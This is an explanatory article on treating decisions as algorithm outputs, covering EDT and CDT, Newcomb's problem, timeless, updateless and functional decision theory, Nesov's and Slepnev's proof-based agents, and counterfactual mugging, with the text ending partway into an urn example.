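# Decision theory for algorithms: choosing as a program that controls mathematical structures

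## What does it mean to treat a decision as the output of an algorithm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the field treats the thing chosen as an act, such as taking a box or signing a confession. Since 2009 a small group of writers, many of them on the web forum LessWrong, has instead treated a choice as the output of an algorithm, meaning a procedure that maps inputs to outputs. The same algorithm may run in more than one place, so the agent asks what would follow, wherever the algorithm's result matters, if it returned one output rather than another. This approach makes a difference when somebody has predicted the choice or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice, but not when someone is just choosing a sandwich.

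### Expected utility and the word "if"

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the same starting point. Assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. Multiply that number by the probability of the outcome if the agent performs a given act, and add up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent should perform the act with the highest sum:

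EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act and o ranges over the possible outcomes. The rival theories differ on what "if a" means, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat them as competing interpretations of this "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of the outcome under an intervention. The agent imagines setting the act to a, changing whatever the act causes and holding everything else fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out much of the mathematics of causal graphs, writes this operation as "do".

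EDT: choose the act that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: choose the act that maximises Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The two sums are equal whenever an act correlates only with things it causes, as is true of most everyday acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example where they differ. Suppose (falsely) that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −10. She puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2 under the EDT formula, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes. Under the CDT formula, her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds 1, so she smokes. CDT looks right here, although some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving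 already has the bad news, so the act adds no evidence.

### Newcomb's problem

Many people think Newcomb's problem, the case that made the split famous, supports the opposite conclusion. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969).

A predictor, often called Omega, has an excellent record of forecasting people's choices. It presents the agent with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has already made its prediction and left. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

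| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent cannot now affect whether the box is full, so it holds the probability of a full box fixed at some number q while it compares the acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes.

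An EDT agent lets the probability move with the act. Let p be the chance that Omega has predicted correctly, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and let utility equal dollars. Then:

One-boxing: 1,000,000p

Two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, that is, when p > 0.5005. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives the same figure in a passage quoted in the blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025). So Omega needs no superhuman powers, since any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

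An EDT agent one-boxes only if Omega's prediction varies with the agent's choice, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose nine people in ten one-box, and Omega predicts one-boxing for everybody. Omega is right 90% of the time, but the box is full whatever the agent does, so an EDT agent who knows this takes both. In general, if Omega is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, the agent one-boxes when p₁ + p₂ > 1.001. In this example p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the condition is not met.

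The difficulty is explaining how it varies and why. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) trace the two conflicting recommendations to different assumptions about the network of probabilities that links choice to prediction. Philosophers have argued over the right answer for more than fifty years, and Schwarz sees no consensus coming.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

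In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) presents the game in a form that shows its similarity to the problem of Omega's boxes. Each player may take a transparent box containing $1,000. A player who declines gains nothing by it, but his partner receives $1 million. The table above also describes this game if the left column is labeled "partner declines" and the right column "partner takes".

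Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a case where the partner is an exact copy. The two deterministic agents know they are identical and choose once, without communicating. The CDT agent again assigns its partner some fixed probability of cooperating and again finds defection better. Its copy does the same, so with Lewis's stakes each gets $1,000, when each could have had a million if both had cooperated. The agent's calculation gives weight to an impossible case, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects.

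Soares and Fallenstein also compare changing a single run of an algorithm with choosing the algorithm itself. Suppose a programmer can rewrite one of the agents after the copying. She should make it defect, as CDT implies, because the rewrite won't change what the other agent does. But if she is writing the algorithm that both agents will run, she should not write one that follows CDT, because she is then choosing what the algorithm returns for both of them.

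### One computation, many runs

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the distinction with calculators. Two of them, on opposite sides of the globe, work out 6,288 + 1,048. There are two runs, with separate circuits and separate histories, but only one sum. Someone who sees 7,336 on the first display can be nearly sure of the second, and neither display caused the other. If a coincidence has also made both calculators pink, that is a correlation of another kind: had the owner of one bought green, the other would still be pink. The relation between the displays, which holds because of what the machines compute, is logical dependence. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a wider term, "subjunctive dependence", which also takes in ordinary causation.)

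This applies even if Omega is not a duplicate of the agent, as long as it has some model of the agent, on paper or in its head, that usually reaches the same decision. Errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a statement that logic has already settled, held by someone who has not done the working. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the complete physical state of each at the start but has not worked out the product. By the usual rules for causal graphs, knowing the physical states should screen off each machine from the other, so any remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be uncorrelated. But if the observer learns that the Mars display reads 56,088, they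 will immediately expect the same on Venus. An agent that has not finished deliberating is uncertain about its own output in the same way.

### Dai's question

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) poses the whole problem from the position of an agent that is an AI's decision algorithm. The agent can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string. "Run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the designer wants to know what S should be. Dai proposes that the agent ask what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of Z.

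If S returns Y and not Z on input X, any program that calls S with that input will receive Y, and someone who knows the rest of the program can work out how this changes its later execution. Dai called these effects computational consequences. The choice of Y also bears on programs that never call S but call a logically related subroutine, such as one that is written differently but always gives the same result, one that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai called this wider class of effects logical consequences. Finally, he included the physical world by treating the universe itself as a program, or more generally a mathematical object, that contains S. A program that represents the agent's whole situation in this way is called a world program.

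In the dilemma against a copy, the world program runs S on X in two rooms and pays out according to the two results. If S returns "cooperate", it does so in both rooms and the agent gets a million. If it returns "defect", the agent gets a thousand. The agent doesn't need to assign a probability to the copies choosing differently, because S returns the same result in both rooms. This argument assumes that both copies receive the same input. Two copies that have spent the morning in different rooms have different memories and therefore different inputs, so the agent has to work out whether S would treat the difference as relevant.

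Such an agent must also estimate consequences it cannot compute exactly. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and called logical uncertainty an open problem.

### Where the idea came from

Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar argument in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter argued that if reason dictates an answer to a symmetric dilemma, all rational players will reach it, so each need only ask which answer would be better if everyone gave it. He called players who reason this way, and expect the others to do the same, superrational.

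He tried it on twenty friends, each of whom would play one letter, C or D, against the other nineteen. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57, and if everyone had defected, $19. The fourteen who defected earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. At least three of the cooperators had reasons of their own, including one who flipped a coin and another who did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The result does not refute an argument about ideal reasoners, but it gives little reason to think that clever people in the same predicament run the same algorithm. An agent that cooperated because it treated them as copies would have earned less than it would have by defecting.

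Gary Drescher took up related ideas in 2006, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit him with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky had been developing timeless decision theory (TDT) but had not published it, and Dai wrote his post of 13 August 2009 partly because he was tired of waiting. Six days later, Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* gave a one-sentence version of TDT: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement."

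TDT keeps CDT's method but changes where the agent intervenes. The agent draws a causal graph of its situation that includes nodes for the unknown results of known computations, such as the product that both the Mars and Venus displays depend on. One of these nodes stands for the output of the agent's own decision computation. The agent conditions on what it knows about the starting state of that computation. Then, for each available act, it sets the output node to that act, updates everything downstream, and adds up the utilities. Copies and predictions of the agent are downstream of the node, so they change with the act, while the cancer gene isn't downstream and stays fixed. The agent in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) therefore one-boxes and cooperates with its twin, but still agrees with CDT in cases like the smoking gene.

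This approach depends on having the right graph. Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general method for drawing one when computations reason about each other without simulating each other exactly. In a philosopher's puzzle, the story supplies the graph, but in 2017 he and Soares still described finding this structure from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

Dai's version became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). According to LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT is evidential, unlike TDT, which is causal: the agent conditions on its output, under a distribution that includes logical uncertainty, and performs no surgery on a graph. In August and September 2010, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked on a stricter variant, in which the agent formally proves the consequences of its possible outputs. The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and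 Soares restated the TDT approach for academic philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT).

### What Dai wanted it for

Newcomb's problem was a small part of Dai's motivation for UDT, although it gets most of the attention. His 2012 post *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* has ten entries, and the last two are Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

Several of the others concern agents who do not know where or when they are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory between awakenings, and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. She may know everything about the experiment except which awakening this is. Dai listed this kind of doubt in general, called "indexical uncertainty", as a separate entry. An agent that picks an output for S may not have to resolve this uncertainty first, because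 the output takes effect at every awakening where S receives the same input.

Another entry is the question of how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist, and a related one concerns "quantum immortality", the idea that an observer always survives in some branch of a branching universe. Dai explained in the comments that before UDT he could not see how a decision could affect a fixed quantum wavefunction. He had considered the idea that deciding means choosing which branch one's consciousness continues into. With UDT he no longer needed that idea, because if the wavefunction is a mathematical object that contains S, how it turns out depends on what S returns.

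The list also includes technical problems. One is how to specify an agent that cares about the outside world and not merely its own sensory inputs. In 2009, Dai proposed doing this by defining preferences over how programs run. Another is how an agent could avoid assuming that its universe is computable. Logical uncertainty is also on the list, although UDT needs a solution to that problem before it can recommend anything. Dai claimed only that UDT was a step towards solving the problems on the list.

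One commenter thought the whole enterprise was overblown, because engineers who wire two robot arms to one controller, or to two identical controllers, already treat the command as a single variable without worrying about causality. Dai replied that his interest was mostly philosophical at first, and that in 1997, before he became interested in AI, he was asking how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. The commenter has a point about exact copies. But an engineer has no wiring diagram for a predictor that reasons about the agent in some other way, so the agent must work out for itself what depends on its output.

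## How can an agent control a program whose output is already fixed?

An agent that searches its world program for calls to its own algorithm, S, can trace what Dai called the computational consequences of its choice. The search misses many of the wider logical consequences, because a subroutine can be related to S without sharing any of its code.

The agent has to work out the relation, which may be only partial. A program that depends on just the first bit of S's output runs differently when the agent picks 10 over 01, but not when it picks 10 over 11. Dai's sketch in *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't address this difficulty in the step where the AI looks for where a program calls S. The "mathematical intuition" he assumed has to supply whatever that search leaves out.

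### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains why the agent shouldn't rely on finding itself in the program at all. A control problem in engineering normally comes with an explicit dependence: a formula that gives the outcome for each setting of some control variables, and a cost function to rank the outcomes. Nesov starts from a version of Newcomb's problem that lacks such a formula. Vladimir Slepnev had written it a few weeks earlier, and in slightly simplified notation it runs:

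```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() is 2, else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() is 2, else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

If agent() returns 1, the agent takes only the opaque box, and if it returns 2, the agent takes both boxes. The first call to agent() in world() is Omega's forecast, and the second is the agent's choice. Both are constant programs, which take no inputs and whose code alone determines what they return. Replacing the two calls with the code of agent() gives one longer program that computes a single number, so the calls are not a variable that can be adjusted.

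In Nesov's second version, Omega predicts by some method of its own:

```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() is 2, else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() is 2, else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here agent2() returns the same value as agent(), and the agent knows this, but the two programs may otherwise be completely different. An agent that looks for calls to itself in world2() finds only one, in the second line, and may conclude that it influences the outcome only through that call. It then treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, as CDT does, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

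The third version, world3(action), is meant to be more helpful because it takes the agent's action as a parameter, which is filled by the output of agent(). The forecast still comes from agent2(), so the problem is the same as before, but the parameter now marks where the agent's decision enters. Nesov thinks this makes matters worse, because it favors one dependence over another that matters just as much. He proposes defining a program with no inputs that runs world3(agent()), which becomes world2() again after substitution. The agent must then work out all the dependences from scratch, without being told where the two programs were joined.

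A commenter asked why the agent couldn't replace each call to agent() with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the higher payoff. This works for world(), but in world2() the substitution leaves agent2() unchanged, so the agent two-boxes again. Slepnev admitted in a similar exchange that his own method, which looks for proofs about the program, adds little when all the calls are easy to find. But it lets the agent account for agent2() if there is a proof that agent2() returns the same value as agent(). If the chooser's line also used a different but equivalent program, the agent's code would appear nowhere in the world program. An agent that could prove all the programs equivalent would still make the same decision.

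This is closer to real life than it may look, since a physical description of a person doesn't label any part as the agent. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this point against CDT. A sufficiently accurate model would represent the agent as a collection of transistors or neurons, and it isn't obvious how to turn that into a causal graph with the action as a single node. So CDT also needs someone to identify the agent in the model before it can recommend an action.

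Inferring the dependences avoids the bias, but the agent may fail to infer them. The world2() example assumes the agent knows that agent2() agrees with it, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs return the same value. An agent that fails to find the connection will two-box for $1,000, however good its decision theory is.

### What the agent does not know

An obvious objection is that the agent has nothing left to control, because the output of world2() is already fixed. If the agent's code leads it to one-box, world2() returns 1,000,000, and that was true before anyone ran any program.

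Nesov answers that an output can be fixed even if the agent can't work it out. The agent knows some logical facts and can infer more, but usually not enough to calculate what its world program returns. Statements about its own output, such as "agent() = 1", are unusual because the agent can't normally deduce whether they are true before it decides, but it can make them true or false by choosing what to return. It can therefore assume each statement in turn and infer what follows.

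Suppose agent() = 1. Then agent2() = 1, because the two agree, so the opaque box holds the million, and the agent doesn't take the extra thousand. Suppose instead that agent() = 2. Then agent2() = 2, the opaque box is empty, and the agent collects the thousand. This gives two implications:

If agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000.

If agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000.

Nesov calls the pair a moral argument, meaning a provable statement that the agent's program treats as a reason to perform a particular action. Here the program returns 1, the output with the larger payoff. The second implication then has a false premise. In standard logic, such an implication is true whatever its conclusion, so it carries no information about world2(). But by returning 1, the agent makes the premise of the first implication true, so world2() returns 1,000,000.

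A chess program's code and the position on the board determine its next move, but the program still has to search, because the search is how the code determines the move. The objection would also wrongly imply that the program could skip the search and play just as well. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) defends a similar view of people, using computational models meant to show that choice, and reasoning about what would happen if one took a given action, are compatible with a mechanical universe.

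Control in this sense depends on who is reasoning. An observer with more computing time who has already worked out that agent() returns 1 has only one outcome left to consider. The agent still has two to consider because it hasn't finished computing its output.

### Why the other option still looks possible

If the agent one-boxes, "agent() = 2" is false in the same way as "7 is even", so no consistent world exists in which the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Yet the agent reasons about that world without running into a contradiction. Slepnev (2010) explains why in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

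His agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U", then returns the A with the highest U it has found. (A later section covers how well this search works and how it can go wrong.) Suppose it proved both that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that it pays $2,000. Then "agent() = 2" would imply a contradiction, and therefore anything, including that two-boxing pays a trillion dollars. With a few more steps the agent would prove this, prefer the trillion to the million from one-boxing, and return 2. But then "agent() = 2" would be true, and the contradiction would follow from a true premise, making arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, and the length limit leaves room for those few steps, the agent finds only one payoff for each option, and each option looks like an ordinary possible world.

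The agent can't follow this reasoning itself to conclude that it will return 1 and thereby rule out the alternative. As the discussion under Slepnev's post explains, the reasoning assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. An agent that could prove too early that it won't return 2 could also prove any payoff for returning 2.

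This argument guarantees the payoff only for the option the agent takes. Another commenter imagined that the search finds a payoff of 5 for output 1 and 1,000 for output 2. The agent returns 2 and receives 1,000, but the argument doesn't establish that it would have received 5 by returning 1. The commenter could see no clear meaning in that claim beyond the search having found the corresponding theorem.

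The same commenter gave an example to show that true beliefs are not enough to guide the agent. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2. Instead of using proofs, it consults a module that assigns probabilities to implications. The module gives 99% to "if the output is 1, the payoff is 1" and 99% to "if the output is 2, the payoff is 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have got. Yet both implications are true, the second because it describes what happened and the first because its premise is false. So the agent needs implications that it can derive from the definitions before it knows which action it will take.

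Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and FDT relies on counterpossibles openly. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that both CDT and FDT compute expected utility by "imaging", which moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where some supposition holds. In CDT, the agent supposes that it performs a certain act. In FDT, it supposes that its decision algorithm has a certain output, and for a fixed algorithm the nearest such world may be an impossible one. Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead. That seems a fair alternative for a human, who could have had a different character without any change to arithmetic. It helps less with an agent that knows its own source code. Such an agent would have to imagine having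 been built with different code, which raises the old question of whether the code inside the predictor changes too.

On Nesov's account, the possible worlds, like the dependences, are derived from the definitions of the agent and its actual environment. He therefore needs no theory of nearby impossible worlds, and the person who poses the problem doesn't have to list the possible worlds or assign them values. The agent values only the actual outcome, and the apparent value of the alternatives is a by-product of the implications the agent proves.

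### From programs to axioms

The agent never runs the world program in this procedure. It only proves statements about the program, so it could also reason about objects that aren't programs. Nesov made this generalization a month later, in October 2010.

Nesov begins with a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or standard set theory, and adds two symbols, A and U, with axioms that define them. A is the action the agent actually takes, and U is the resulting utility. The definition of A comes from the agent's program. The definition of U, which he calls the agent's preference, can be any set of axioms, including axioms about infinite sets or other objects no computer could produce. The agent then looks for theorems of the form "if A = a, then U = u", where a is an action it can perform.

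The agent has to work from these definitions, not from the values they determine. Suppose it learned at the start that U = 1,000, and then proved that if A = 1, then U = 500. From these it could prove that A = 1 implies a contradiction, and hence that A = 1 implies U = 100,000. It would then return 1 because of that proof, making the contradiction true. A consistent agent therefore either doesn't learn the value of U while deliberating or has no such theorem to prove.

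To solve the problem, the agent has to recover the explicit dependence that Nesov removed from it. It looks for a function F for which it can prove F(A) = U and work out F(a) for every available action a. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. Without the second requirement, the agent could define F as equal to U everywhere, which would be correct but wouldn't help it choose. Two such functions can't give different values for an available action, because the agent could then prove two different payoffs for it. In textbook decision problems the agent is given F at the outset, whereas Nesov considers finding F to be most of what the agent has to do.

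He named this kind of influence ambient control, and the theory of it ambient decision theory, because the agent has no given location from which to act: "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere". The theory uses only what the agent can prove, whereas Dai's version uses probabilities from mathematical intuition. In principle, ambient decision theory covers any structure definable by axioms, but most structures don't vary with what the agent does. If U is the hundredth digit of pi, the agent can at best prove the same value under every action, so it has no control over U.

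The theory also doesn't require a deterministic universe. The axioms must fix the value of U, but they can define it using a random process, for example as the average payoff of a lottery.

### Is "control" the right word?

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in one sentence, telling the agent to choose "as though" controlling an output. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drops the "as though" in his essay *Can you control the past*. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic AI systems, exact copies of each other, in identical simulated rooms far apart. Each room has a whiteboard. If one twin wants certain words to appear on the other's board, it need only write them on its own. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the boards differ, it will fail, however whimsical it tries to be. No signal passes between the twins, and they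 can be too far apart for one to arrive in time.

Carlsmith thinks this is control, and that it extends to the past. Suppose the copying happened on Monday and the twins choose on Friday. Monday's state and the rules by which it develops already imply Friday's choice. So by choosing on Friday, the agent settles what Monday's state was always going to lead to, and anyone who kept an untouched copy of that state can run it afterwards to check. The agent doesn't change Monday the way someone changes what's in a fridge from milk to juice. But in a deterministic world it doesn't change the future that way either, and people usually still say they control some of the future.

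Some philosophers who don't work on algorithms have partly accepted that an agent can control facts that are already fixed. Schwarz, writing about puzzles of choice under deterministic laws, notes that one could block certain arguments by denying that the state of the world 10,000 years ago is outside our present control. He credits Cian Dorr with a strong case that the past of a deterministic world counterfactually depends on the present. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives causation a larger role. He thinks Newcomb cases support CDT, while certain examples due to Arif Ahmed support EDT. He proposes judging an option by possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision doesn't causally affect. Those facts include the contents of Omega's box, so on this proposal the agent doesn't control them.

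A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a problem with judging the twins' choices in hindsight. Suppose both twins have defected, and somebody tells one of them, "If you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated too." The reader thought this could be formally proved from the description of the case. But "if you had cooperated, your twin would still have defected" seemed provable too, since everyone now knows that this deterministic program defects. Neither claim now has more logical support than the other, because the premise they share is known to be false. While the twins are still deliberating, neither can prove that it will defect, so they can derive only the first claim.

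Nate Soares replied to Carlsmith in *Notes on “Can you control the past?”* that the sense of magic comes from a mistaken idea of what "you" refers to. If two bodies run the same mind on the same observations, he argues, there is no further fact about which of them is you. You are both, so it is no surprise that both arms move when you decide to move your arm. For anything short of a full duplicate, Soares attributes the control to the shared algorithm, not to the person. He imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, who can't predict what someone will draw on a whiteboard but can easily predict whether they will one-box. The only part of the person that Omicron's reasoning contains is their decision procedure for simple problems. Similarly, suppose one person checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1,331 to decide a bet, and another later does the same division while testing whether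 1,331 is prime. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation, rather than the shared division, caused the bet.

Soares also limits how far back the control reaches. An algorithm controls what comes after each of its runs, and some of those runs, such as the one in Omicron's head, happen before the person chooses. The algorithm controls nothing earlier than its first run.

Carlsmith suspected that the disagreement was partly about the best way to talk. Soares had given the example of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Two players may make the same calculation and both choose the stag, yet Soares wouldn't say that either controls the other. Carlsmith found this coherent but could still imagine feeling in control of a partner who predicted him well enough. The choice of description matters in practice,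 though, because someone who thinks "I control my partner" is more likely to expect too much than someone who asks which computation the two share. For example, if the players were offered a bonus for drawing identical pictures, they would probably miss it, because what they drew would depend on all the ways in which they differ. Carlsmith had noted that the sense of control is strongest when the twins match whatever they do and for whatever reason, and that it weakens as the similarity becomes partial.

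A more radical reply rejects the idea of control. In a 2018 post, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, the LessWrong user shminux compares an agent to a passenger with a fake steering wheel. On this view, the agent only learns which possible world it lives in. The twins have two possible worlds, one where both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each and one where both defect and get $1,000 each. A world where they choose differently is as impossible as one where 1 = 2. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also has two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer, and causal independence is irrelevant.

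The method is short and its answers agree with UDT's, but it depends on which worlds are listed. An observer who has run the twins' code would list only one, and an observer who doesn't know that the twins reason alike would list four. To list exactly two, the agent must know how the programs are related without yet knowing what they return, as Nesov's agent does with world2(). The list therefore already relies on an inference about dependence that the method doesn't state.

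The first commenter on the post objected that real cars have real steering wheels, and that people readily talk about what a driverless car decided. We can make this objection precise by comparing the agent with a passenger, who sees the same landscape whatever they would have liked to see. If someone rewrote world2() so that two-boxing paid the million and one-boxing the thousand, the agent would run the same procedure on the new definitions and return 2. Unlike the passenger's view, the agent's output depends on how much it values each option, and the result of world2() depends on that output.

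## How does updateless decision theory choose an output?

The agent in world2() knows which program describes its situation and can prove what follows from each output. Dai designed updateless decision theory for agents that may lack both this knowledge and these proofs. An agent might not know how a coin landed, or might be only fairly sure that a predictor reasons as it does. It therefore keeps a list of world programs and assigns probabilities to the consequences of each output.

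### The first version, UDT1

Dai described the algorithm in prose. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out formally, as a list of things the designer of a UDT1 agent has to supply:

- a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, for the different ways the agent's situation might be
- the inputs X that the agent might receive and the outputs Y that it might return
- the possible execution histories of each program, where an execution history is a record of everything that happens when the program runs
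- a utility function U, which gives a number to each combination E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ of histories, one per program
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X

On receiving X, the agent scores each output by adding up over all the combinations E, and returns the output with the highest score:

EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

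In world2(), Omega predicts the agent's choice with its own program, agent2(). Nesov's agent needed a proof that agent2() agrees with it. A UDT1 agent can instead use a mathematical intuition that assigns 90% probability to this agreement, whichever output the agent considers. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so the agent one-boxes.

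The utility function covers all the worlds together because an agent's preferences about one may depend on what happens in another. Somebody might want a language to survive in at least one world, for example, and not care how many. Usually the preferences are simpler, and U splits into a weighted sum:

U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

In UDT1, each world program has its own utility function u and a weight w. The weights add up to 1 and form the agent's prior, which never changes. They represent the agent's uncertainty about which program describes the world, while M represents its uncertainty about how a given program will run.

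An agent using EDT or CDT in the usual way first conditions on X, which rules out every world where it would have seen something else. In UDT1, X only tells the agent which of its possible calls it is answering, which the 2024 post *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes as "locating yourself".

### What UDT1 leaves open

Almost all the difficulty is in M. The formalism requires only that its probabilities add up to 1 for each input and output, so a very foolish M would still give a valid UDT1 agent. If M insisted that one-boxing always empties the opaque box, the agent would two-box. McAllister believes that Dai generally imagines M reading the full source code of the world programs, but the formalism doesn't require that either. It needs M to know enough about the programs to produce probabilities, by whatever means. (Later researchers have built formal models of logical uncertainty that might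 do part of this job.)

The designer also has to translate what people want faithfully into a utility function over execution histories, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* calls the second major open problem, after logical uncertainty. The use of expected utility to handle mathematical uncertainty was a "temporary placeholder", and Dai described a brute-force search over outputs only because it was simple to explain. UDT1 is therefore closer to a template than to a runnable program, because it shows how to get from beliefs about logical consequences to a choice but doesn't supply those beliefs.

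### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example was Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. The agent knows all this, and Omega tells it that the coin landed heads. Should the agent pay?

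Dai wrote the problem as a program that takes the coin as its parameter. Slightly tidied, it runs:

```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is "heads":
        if S("heads") is "give $100":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin is "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") is "give $100":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

P("heads") and P("tails") are the two world programs, each with a weight of one half. Dai let utility equal the final balance. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

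| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that conditions on heads compares $0 with $100 and refuses. A UDT1 agent pays, because S("heads") affects both programs. P("tails") never calls S directly, but it runs Omega_Predict, whose result depends on what S returns for "heads". What S would return for "tails" affects neither program.

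Omega doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the chance that it predicts payment if the agent's output is to pay, and q the chance that it predicts payment if the agent's output is to refuse. The agent's mathematical intuition has to estimate both by examining Omega_Predict. Then:

Pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 5,000q

Paying is better when 5,000(p − q) > 50, or p − q > 0.01. If Omega has the same accuracy r for payers and refusers, then p = r and q = 1 − r, so the condition becomes 2r − 1 > 0.01, or r > 0.505, which is half a percentage point above the accuracy of a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, paying is worth $4,550 and refusing $600.

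The threshold of 0.01 is the cost divided by the prize, $100 over $10,000. As in Newcomb's problem, the best choice depends on whether the prediction varies with it. If Omega predicts that everybody will pay, p and q are both 1, and refusing is worth $5,100, compared with $5,050 for paying.

The result also depends on utility being linear in money. If the agent's utility were the logarithm of its balance, ending up with $0 would be infinitely bad, and the agent would refuse no matter how large the prize was.

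A programmer who writes the agent before the toss has a simple reason to make it pay, since an agent that pays can expect $4,950 more than one that refuses. But once the agent has seen heads, paying means losing $100 with no chance of receiving the $10,000. Whether it should still pay is the main dispute about updatelessness. A later section discusses this dispute and a harder variant in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

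### Learning without updating

An agent running UDT1 can learn even though it never updates. At a blackjack table, for example, it can play its hand without worrying about all the other hands the dealer might have dealt. Dai's second example shows why this is possible.

An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. If the ball is red, the agent scores the logarithm of that probability. If it is white, the agent scores the logarithm of one minus that probability. The score is at most zero, and it is very negative when the agent is confident and wrong.

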